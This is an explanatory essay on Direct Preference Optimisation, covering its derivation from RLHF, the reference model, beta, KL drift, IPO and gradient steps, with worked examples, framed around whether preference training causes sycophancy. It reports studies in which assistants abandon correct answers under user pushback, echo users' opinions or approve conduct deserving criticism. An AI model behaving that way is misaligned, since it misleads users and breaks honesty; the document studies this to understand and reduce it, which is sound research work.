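# How Direct Preference Optimisation moves a model away from its reference model, and what that does to agreement with users

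## Preference training and the problem of agreement

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) is a method for training language models on comparisons. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to the reinforcement learning developers had been using for this purpose, and it is now a common late stage in training chat assistants.

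Chat assistants also have a well-documented fault called sycophancy. They agree with users who are wrong or approve of conduct that deserves criticism. Many researchers blame preference training. To judge whether DPO is to blame, we first need to know what it means for a model to assign a probability to an answer, and then how DPO changes those probabilities.

### The probability of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. RLHF Book's *Definitions* states this factorisation for any sequence of tokens.

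Suppose a user asks what 18 − 12 is, and take the three-token answer "It is 6". Say the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the opening token, "is" a probability of 0.8 after "It", and "6" a probability of 0.9 after "It is". The answer then has probability

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum (all logarithms here are natural ones):

−0.693 − 0.223 − 0.105 ≈ −1.02, which is log 0.36.

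A real calculation includes one more factor, for the token that ends the answer. Training code adds log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities because the product soon becomes too small to work with. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in ten billion, but its log-probability is about −21. Differences between log-probabilities are also easy to interpret. For example, a rise of 0.693 means that the probability has doubled.

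The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so when training raises the probability of one answer, it must lower the probability of others. This constraint does not determine which ones. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, when treating it as a probability distribution over answers.

### The order of training

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing time. The network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it.

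Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches that model to answer instructions. Developers collect instructions with a good response to each, and training raises the log-probability of the tokens in those responses. This data contains only responses to imitate. Preference training, which includes DPO, adds responses to avoid. Many developers then finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as solving maths problems with known solutions or writing code that must pass tests.

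*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pre-trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then turned the base models into a chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, using SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on largely checkable tasks. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in the same family, producing the base model took about 47 days, and all later stages took about nine. The team also published its training data and the saved model, or checkpoint, from the end of each stage. This is valuable for studying sycophancy because outsiders can test the same model before and after DPO, whereas they can test most commercial assistants only as finished products.

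### Preference pairs, rewards and reinforcement learning

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, the *chosen* one and the *rejected* one. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Most people can pick the better of two summaries faster than they can write a good one. The judge may be a paid worker, a user of a chat service or, increasingly, another language model.

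To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about how they come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a numerical reward, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have equal rewards, the judge is equally likely to pick either. If the gap between their rewards is 0.405, exp(−0.405) is 0.667, so the judge picks the higher-reward answer with probability 1/1.667, or 60%. A gap of about 2.2 raises this to 90%. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities, so the judge's choices can be used to infer only reward differences, not absolute levels. The formula makes the strong assumption that all answers to a prompt sit on a single scale, so it can't represent a group of judges who prefer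 A to B, B to C and C to A.

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers start from an SFT model, sample pairs of answers from it and have people label them. They then fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, to make the observed choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.405 higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is −log 0.6, or 0.51. If it scores the chosen answer 0.405 lower, the loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

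Left alone, that last step can go badly wrong. The reward model learned from answers that the SFT model wrote, and its scores become unreliable for text of a very different sort. A policy that pursues the score without limit can end up in just that territory, or collapse into a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model, which is normally the SFT model itself. The measure of distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

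KL = sum over all answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability of y under the policy and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. The logarithm inside the sum is the *log-ratio* of the answer, so the KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the answers that the policy gives. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, about 0.19. Each log-ratio is weighted by the policy's probability for that answer, so a steep fall in an answer the policy has almost stopped giving contributes very little.

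RLHF maximises the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. The developer sets beta, and a smaller value allows a larger departure from the reference model. Suppose the reference model chooses between responses A and B 50–50, and the reward model scores A above B by 0.405. Moving to 80–20 in favour of A raises the average reward by 0.3 × 0.405, or 0.12. If beta is 1, the penalty is 0.19, so the move lowers the objective. If beta is 0.1, the penalty is only 0.02, so the move raises it.

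This requires several networks and constant sampling from the policy during training. DPO starts from the same objective but drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using a loss built from log-ratios.

### What counts as sycophancy

A workable definition of sycophancy is agreeing with or validating a user when the facts or sound judgement call for correction, which is close to the definition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). It covers what a model outputs, whatever the motive. Researchers have not settled on this definition, though. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that they used the word for quite different behaviours. They also asked 106 researchers to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours were. Individual raters differed widely, but the behaviour with the highest average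 rating was switching from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back.

Tests of how models respond to pushback take two turns. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants sometimes dropped correct answers, and one, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled test. They selected 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study first answered correctly, then applied 11 challenges of varying force and counted how often the models changed their answers. Because the models had first answered correctly, simple ignorance cannot explain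 the changes.

Another kind of test measures how often a model echoes a user's opinions. In evaluation sets by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question of politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of replies that match the user's view. Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so the score measures echoing rather than error. A model that ignored the user's description would still match about half the time if users' views were evenly split between the two positions.

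Personal advice requires a different approach. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", meaning the self-image a person wants to keep up. Its data includes posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel and readers vote. A model counts as sycophantic if it approves of a poster whom the forum condemned, or if it clears both parties when given each side's account of the same quarrel separately. Crowd opinion is a weaker standard than fact, but the comparison with human advice-givers is still informative. The models preserved face far more often than people did.

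These behaviours do not rise and fall together. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a pushback benchmark, but the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found directions in models' internal activations that correspond to agreeing with false claims and to praising the user. They could strengthen or weaken either behaviour with little effect on the other. If DPO raises a model's score on one of these behaviours, that is therefore weak evidence about its scores on the rest.

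### Agreeing with a user who is right

Agreeing with a user is not a fault in itself. Vennemeyer and colleagues illustrate this with the earlier sum, 18 − 12. A model that answers "5" to a user who believes the answer is 5 is being sycophantic, but one that answers "6" to a user who believes it is 6 is simply correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use the same distinction in their measurements in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They first judge whether the user's claim is valid, and count agreement as a failure only where the claim called for correction, qualification or resistance.

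Changes of answer need the same care. SycEval labels a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive", but counts both in its overall sycophancy rate. *FIGS* (2026) objects to this combined rate, which gives a model a worse score for accepting a valid correction. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) focus on the regressive rate for this reason in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, would go further and judge a change by the evidence the model had when it changed its answer, whether or not the new answer is right. By that standard, a model that switches to the right answer only because the user sounded displeased has still given way too easily. This seems the better standard, though it is harder to score automatically.

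Comparing a model's response to users with its response to reliable sources also guards against rewarding stubbornness. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopt an answer when a user suggests it and when an apparently reliable source does. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the more credible source made the suggestion, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%, on a set of questions where half the suggestions were correct. Opus's low rate with users may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to change its answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise reports that methods meant to cure sycophancy often made models less willing to revise an answer when given real evidence.

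### Why suspicion falls on preference training

In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. People like to hear that they are right, so some will label the agreeable answer as better. A reward model fitted to those labels can learn that "agreement is good", as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* puts it, and a policy trained against it will then agree more, including with false claims. DPO has no separate reward model, but it learns from the same kind of preference pairs, so it could pick up the same bias.

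Yang and colleagues object that researchers have repeated this account much more often than they have checked it against the earlier stages of training. If a model already agrees too readily after SFT, its reference model does too, and a penalty for moving away from that reference model would preserve that habit along with the rest of its behaviour. Studies of DPO therefore need to test both whether training on labelled pairs pushes a model towards agreement and whether the reference model limits that push.

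## Theory: where the DPO loss comes from and what the reference model does in it

Before DPO, researchers had worked out a formula for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the policy, then derived the DPO loss from the result.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt and write r(y) for the reward of answer y. RLHF then maximises the average, over the answers the policy gives, of

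r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β = log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if it added up to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, Z, makes it one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence of the policy from π*, minus log Z. Z depends on the rewards, the reference model and beta, but not on the policy, so training can only change the KL term. That term reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

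In other words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/beta) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here is an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, beta = 1 | Best policy, beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

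C has the highest reward, but at beta = 1 it is still less probable than B because its probability under the reference model is only 0.10. Halving beta squares the multipliers, which raises C's probability to two thirds.

Nobody can use this formula directly on a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation.

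### Turning the formula around

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The first term, beta times the log-ratio, is the *implicit reward*. In the example with beta = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is the true reward minus log Z (0.77), so the gaps from A to B and from B to C are still one point each.

Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards. Both contain the same β log Z, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the intractable sum disappears. What remains is

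P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(margin),

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) is the logistic function and the *margin* is

β log(π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)).

Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training in the place of π* and fit it to the judges' choices as one would fit a reward model. The DPO loss on a pair is therefore

−log σ(margin),

and training minimises its average over the dataset.

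The DPO loss for one preference pair depends on four log-probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −45 and the rejected one −48, and the policy gives them −42 and −50. The log-ratios are +3 and −2, a difference of 5. At beta = 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The reference model stays frozen, so developers can compute its two log-probabilities for each pair once, before training starts.

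### How beta sets the size of the change

If 90% of judges prefer the chosen answer, the matching margin is log 9, or about 2.2. The policy produces that margin by changing the odds, which are the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's. The table gives the factor by which the policy must multiply the reference model's odds.

| Share preferring the chosen answer | beta = 1 | beta = 0.5 | beta = 0.1 |
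|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |
| 99% | 99 | 9,801 | 9 × 10^19 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarisation task. If a 3.5-billion-fold change in the relative probability of two 200-token answers is split evenly between them, the probability of each token changes by only 5% to 6% on average.

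### When DPO and RLHF give the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f of the prompt, which shifts the reward of every answer to a given prompt by the same amount. Equivalent rewards give the same choice probabilities under Bradley–Terry, because the difference in reward between any two answers is unchanged. They also have the same best policy. Adding f to every reward multiplies both the term π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) for each answer and the sum of these terms, Z, by exp(f/β), so the factor cancels when each term is divided by Z.

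They use this to prove that each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one implicit reward, the one for which Z equals 1. In the example above, it is −0.77, 0.23, 1.23. DPO therefore loses nothing by working only with implicit rewards, because for any finite rewards behind the judges' choices, some policy has an equivalent implicit reward. The proof assumes that beta is above zero and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Language models formally meet the second condition, since their output layer normally gives every token some probability, however small.

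This theorem covers only what a policy could express. Whether training on real preference pairs produces the RLHF policy depends on further assumptions, and several groups have studied what happens when those assumptions fail.

DPO assumes that a single scale of rewards can describe the judges' preferences. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show how easily real preferences could violate this assumption. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so 69% must prefer A to C. If the true figure is 90%, no set of rewards fits, even though the majority ranks the three answers consistently. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can't remove the resulting error. RLHF's reward model normally makes the same assumption, so this result doesn't favour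 RLHF over DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum even when Bradley–Terry is wrong, provided some reward function minimises the Bradley–Terry loss.

The derivation also assumes the policy can take any probability distribution over answers. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so changing one probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds only the closest approximation to the true reward that the network can express, and that this approximation depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset.

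They give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third. Nearly all the pairs compare the first answer with the third, so DPO raises θ to favour the first, which necessarily makes the second and best answer less likely. At θ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.88. This would happen even if every label in the dataset fairly reflected the judges' preferences. RLHF with the true reward would not have made the policy worse than its starting point, because it could have left θ at 0. A one-parameter model is an extreme case, and we can't tell from this example how large the effect is in a network with billions of parameters.

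Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection to the equivalence in *The Importance of Online Data*. They argue that it requires the implicit reward to be right for every possible answer, whereas training on a sample can at best make it accurate on average over answers like those in the sample. I think this is the most important gap between the derivation and practice, because the preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of what a model could write.

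### What the reference model does in the loss

The DPO loss depends only on how much the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers differ from the reference model's. Training normally starts with the policy as an exact copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio and margin is 0 and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.693. This holds whether the reference model already favoured the chosen answer or strongly favoured the rejected one.

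Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.1, and training changes these to 0.002 and 0.05. The margin is now positive, so by DPO's measure the policy ranks the pair correctly, yet it is still 25 times more likely to give the rejected answer. As Wills and colleagues explain, a positive margin means that training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer, which may still be the less probable of the two. A model can therefore give in to mistaken users less often than its reference model did, and score well on the DPO loss, but still give in most of the time.

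The reference probability is also a factor in the formula for π*, so an answer with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. An answer with a tiny reference probability needs a very large reward, relative to beta, to become common. The RLHF objective ties a policy to its reference model in this way, but minimising the DPO loss does not necessarily enforce the same tie.

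Minimising the DPO loss does not always produce π*, the optimal policy for the RLHF objective. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a counterexample with three answers. The reference model splits its probability equally between the first two and gives the third none. The dataset has one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which reaches its minimum whenever b is zero. A policy that gives the first answer 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimises the loss, although the formula for π* gives the third answer zero probability. The paper proves that every policy RLHF can reach from a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot produce every policy that does so.

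The reason is that DPO has no separate penalty on drift for answers outside the pairs. Zero probabilities are not essential to the problem. Take a reference model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a dataset in which A beats B. Compare two policies:

| | A | B | C | Odds of A against B | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
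| Policy P | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Policy Q | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 3 | 1.23 |

P and Q have the same DPO loss at every beta, because the loss depends only on the odds of A against B. RLHF would penalise Q heavily, because it samples answers from the policy during training and would keep drawing C, whose probability has risen far above the reference level. DPO never samples from the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO's use of the reference model, which is a fair account of the derivation but overstates what the finished loss restrains.

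A policy that could drift to Q will not necessarily do so, because it starts at the reference model and moves in small steps, which limits the drift somewhat. Song and colleagues measured the drift in a summarisation task by comparing DPO with a version that adds a KL penalty on answers freshly sampled from the policy. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, plain DPO ended at a KL divergence of 44.9 and the penalised version at 27.1. At 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 69.0 and 49.0. GPT-4 also judged the penalised models' summaries to be better, so the additional drift under plain DPO did not improve the summaries.

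### One fixed label per pair

The bottom row of the beta table shows a more basic problem, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raised in October 2023. If judges always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this preference only with an infinite reward gap. The best policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta, because infinity divided by any beta is still infinity.

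Judges are rarely unanimous, but most preference datasets record only one judgement per pair, which hides any disagreement. Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A. If ten people judge the pair and eight choose A, the average loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, about 1.4. Beyond that, the loss on the two dissenting labels rises by more than the loss on the other eight falls. A single label for A looks the same whether 80% or 100% of people prefer it. The loss on that label is log(1 + exp(−margin)), which keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum.

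Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, extend the argument to a whole dataset. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the policy can adjust each answer's probability separately. The loss then approaches its lowest value only as every margin goes to infinity. Any policy that gives every rejected answer zero probability and every chosen answer a probability above zero is a global optimum. Such a policy may put nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the data. Fisch and colleagues note that beta can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change which policies are optimal.

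In principle, RLHF has the same problem of infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels. Its scores stay finite, and the KL penalty can still offset them. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

In a real training run, developers stop long before the margin reaches infinity. There is less and less to gain from widening it, since the loss is already down to 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. The proof by Fisch and colleagues also treats answers as independent, whereas in a real network they share parameters. Beta alone still does not fix how far a DPO-trained model ends up from its reference model, because the learning rate and the number of training steps matter as well.

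### IPO, a loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say the problem arises because RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison. On that scale, raising an answer's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, and certainty has infinite value. They propose maximising the probability of winning instead, still minus beta times the KL divergence. Because a probability can't exceed one, the KL penalty always has some effect.

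They call the resulting method Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO). Write h for the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer, which is the DPO margin before multiplication by beta. Up to a constant factor, the IPO loss on a pair is

(h − 1/(2β))².

The target comes from using each pair in both orders. The pair has a target of 1/β when read as a win for the chosen answer and 0 when read as a loss for the rejected answer, and the best compromise is the midpoint, 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so a policy that has reached h = 8 is penalised for having gone too far. Under DPO, going from 5 to 8 would still lower the loss.

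When the reference model gives two answers 50% each and one is always preferred, DPO's optimum gives the preferred answer 100% at every beta. IPO's optimum gives it 51% at beta = 10, 62% at beta = 1 and 99% at beta = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies for 18,000 steps on three answers, one of which beat both others. DPO moved all the probability to the winner at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when beta was large. These toy problems test the theory, not how useful the method is for language models.

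IPO does not solve the problem of answers outside the pairs. Its loss sets a target for the gap between two log-ratios, and policies P and Q above have the same gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when the pairs leave out some answers the reference model can give, infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss. Song and colleagues prove that when the reference model gives some answers no probability, a policy can minimise the IPO loss and still be infinitely far from the reference model in KL divergence.

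### Matching the reference model to the answers

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues set out, the reference model generates both answers in each pair. The policy is therefore likely to produce such answers at the start of training, and the loss acts on the probabilities that matter most for its behaviour. If a different model generated the answers, the reference model may assign both a very low probability. DPO can then greatly change the odds between two answers that the policy would hardly ever produce, while the answers it does produce change only as a side effect.

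Song and colleagues analyse this in terms of coverage. They assume that the reference model wrote the preference pairs. They prove that DPO then comes close to the best policy if no policy it could learn makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference model does. The guarantee weakens in proportion to C. RLHF needs this limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because its KL penalty keeps the policy within that range.

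Developers often want to reuse public preference data, in which the answers came from other models. Rafailov and colleagues advise using the SFT model that produced the answers as the reference if it is available. Otherwise, they advise making a substitute by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers and starting DPO from there. They did this with a public set of 170,000 dialogues whose answers came from an unknown model. The substitute is only approximate, because it is trained to imitate only the chosen answers, while the original model also wrote the rejected ones.

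Xu and colleagues found some support for the advice. Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers from the preference dataset before DPO raised the share of safe outputs from 55.4% to 71.8%. But that step changed both the policy's starting point and the reference model, so the gain can't be credited to the reference model alone.

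## Theory: what one gradient step does, with numbers

Training moves the policy away from the reference model by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. Each step moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient. For DPO this step has a simple form, so we can work out how it changes the policy's probabilities.

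### A direction and a weight

Write m for the margin of a pair, so that the loss is −log σ(m). The slope of this loss with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin itself is

m = β [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)] − β [log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected)].

The reference model is frozen, so the second bracket is a constant and its gradient is zero. One step of gradient descent on the pair therefore changes the parameters by

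learning rate × β σ(−m) × [gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)],

which is the formula Rafailov and colleagues give. The bracket is a direction: raise the log-probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. The reference model does not appear in it. It appears only in the weight, β σ(−m), a positive number that sets the length of the step.

If the same policy is trained on the same single pair with two different reference models, the first steps point in the same direction and differ only in length. With a batch of many pairs, the reference model can also change the direction of the step, because it affects how much weight each pair gets, but it can't reverse any pair's contribution.

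The factor σ(−m) is the chance, according to the policy's implicit rewards, that a judge would prefer the rejected answer. The larger this mistake, the longer the step:

| Margin | −2.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(−m) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that every pair starts with a margin of zero and a σ term of 0.5. The σ term falls as the margin grows, and it exceeds 0.5 only if training on other pairs has pushed this pair's margin below zero.

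The starting weight is 0.5 at beta = 1 and 0.05 at beta = 0.1, but a small beta need not mean slow training. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by the recent size of its gradients, so a constant factor such as beta largely cancels. Beta then matters mainly inside σ, where it controls how quickly the weight shrinks as the policy's log-ratios change.

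The two halves of the gradient share one weight, but they can affect the finished model differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, collected a DPO-trained model's answers to prompts it had not trained on, then measured whether each half of the gradient pointed towards those answers at checkpoints saved during training. On prompts from the training distribution, the raising half contributed most of the movement towards the answers, and the lowering half had no clear effect. On prompts from another dataset, the raising half pointed towards the answers early in training and the lowering half pointed away from them, but later this reversed. The formula gives the exact gradient for one pair, but it doesn't predict how the trained model will answer a new prompt.

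### Three answers with free logits

A language model computes a score called a logit for each option, then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each with its own logit that training can adjust freely. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is 1 − p with respect to its own logit, where p is that answer's probability, and −q with respect to another answer's logit, where q is that other answer's probability. When we subtract the rejected answer's gradient from the chosen answer's, the probabilities cancel, leaving +1 for the chosen logit, −1 for the rejected logit and 0 for the third.

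Say the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.2, the rejected answer 0.5 and the other answer 0.3. At beta = 1 and a learning rate of 1, the first step moves the first two logits by +0.5 and −0.5:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1 |
| Change in logit | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | |
| Probability × exp(change) | 0.330 | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.933 |
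| Probability after | 0.353 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 1 |

The third answer's probability rises although its logit hasn't changed. The rejected answer lost more than the chosen one gained, so the total fell to 0.933, and dividing by 0.933 to normalise raises every answer's value.

The margin is now 1 and the σ term has fallen to 0.27. A second step gives probabilities of 0.448, 0.241 and 0.311, so this time the third answer becomes less probable. In general, a very small step makes the unlabelled answers more probable if the rejected answer is more probable than the chosen one, and less probable if the chosen answer is more probable.

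The chosen answer rises at every step. Write c, r and o for the probabilities of the chosen, rejected and other answers, and d for the size of the logit change. The new probability of the chosen answer is

c exp(d) / (c exp(d) + r exp(−d) + o) = c / (c + r exp(−2d) + o exp(−d)).

For any positive d, both exponentials on the right are below 1. The denominator is therefore less than c + r + o, which is 1, so the result is greater than c. The same argument in reverse shows that the rejected answer's probability always falls. This holds for any number of other answers, since o can stand for their total.

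Policies P and Q from the previous section had the same DPO loss, although Q put 92% of its probability on an answer outside the pair. Free-logit steps from that example's reference model (0.40, 0.40 and 0.20) lead close to P rather than to Q. When the odds of A against B reach 3, the policy's probabilities are 0.62, 0.21 and 0.18.

Equal and opposite logit changes can still shift probability mostly to the unlabelled answers when the chosen answer starts out very rare. Suppose the chosen answer has probability 0.001, the rejected one 0.9 and everything else 0.099. Raising the chosen answer's logit by 3 and lowering the rejected answer's by 3 changes these to 0.12, 0.27 and 0.60. About four fifths of the probability lost by the rejected answer goes to unlabelled answers. If the rejected answer flatters a mistaken user and the model would hardly ever write the chosen one, the largest gain may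 go to another reply the model already tended to give, and that reply may flatter the user too.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, saw something similar in a small Qwen model. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" and used five correct ones as chosen and five wrong ones as rejected. The model's most probable answer was not a preferred one, and they left it out of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of the chosen answers and lowered that of the rejected ones, but it also made the omitted answer more probable.

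### What changes when answers share parameters

Real answers share a network's parameters instead of having separate logits, so a step meant for one answer also moves others, and the chosen answer can even become less likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows this sharing directly. The experiment took one step on a single pair and was repeated separately for many pairs. The chosen answers and lightly reworded versions of them became more likely, the rejected answers became less likely, and unrelated answers barely changed. With separate logits, the probability of a reworded answer would have changed by the same proportion as that of an unrelated one.

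Even with this sharing, a small enough step on a single pair can't shrink the gap between the two log-probabilities. The gap changes by the learning rate times the weight times the squared length of the direction, and none of these can be negative. The same isn't true in general of the probabilities themselves, although Jian and colleagues state a similar guarantee for them. If the chosen answer goes from 0.01 to 0.02 and the rejected one from 0.50 to 0.60, the log-probability gap moves in favour of the chosen answer, because its probability doubles while the other grows by a fifth. But the rejected answer gains ten times as much probability.

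In the free-logit case, a DPO step moves the logits of the chosen and rejected answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. The same confusion between probabilities and log-probabilities can make DPO seem to act more strongly on the rejected answer. *AdaDPO* (2026) considers a policy that gives the chosen answer probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, and calculates that the training signal on the rejected answer is five times stronger. That is correct for the slope of the loss with respect to each probability, because the slope of log p is 1/p, which is 10 for the chosen answer and 50 for the rejected one. But training adjusts parameters, and in the free-logit case a small step from these values raises the chosen answer's probability about four times as much as it lowers the rejected answer's.

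### When the same answer appears in several pairs

So far each answer has had one label. If an answer wins some comparisons and loses others, its wins push it up and its losses push it down. In their analysis of one step, Kim and colleagues prove that an answer rises when its true win rate is higher than the win rate calculated from the policy's implicit rewards, and falls when it is lower.

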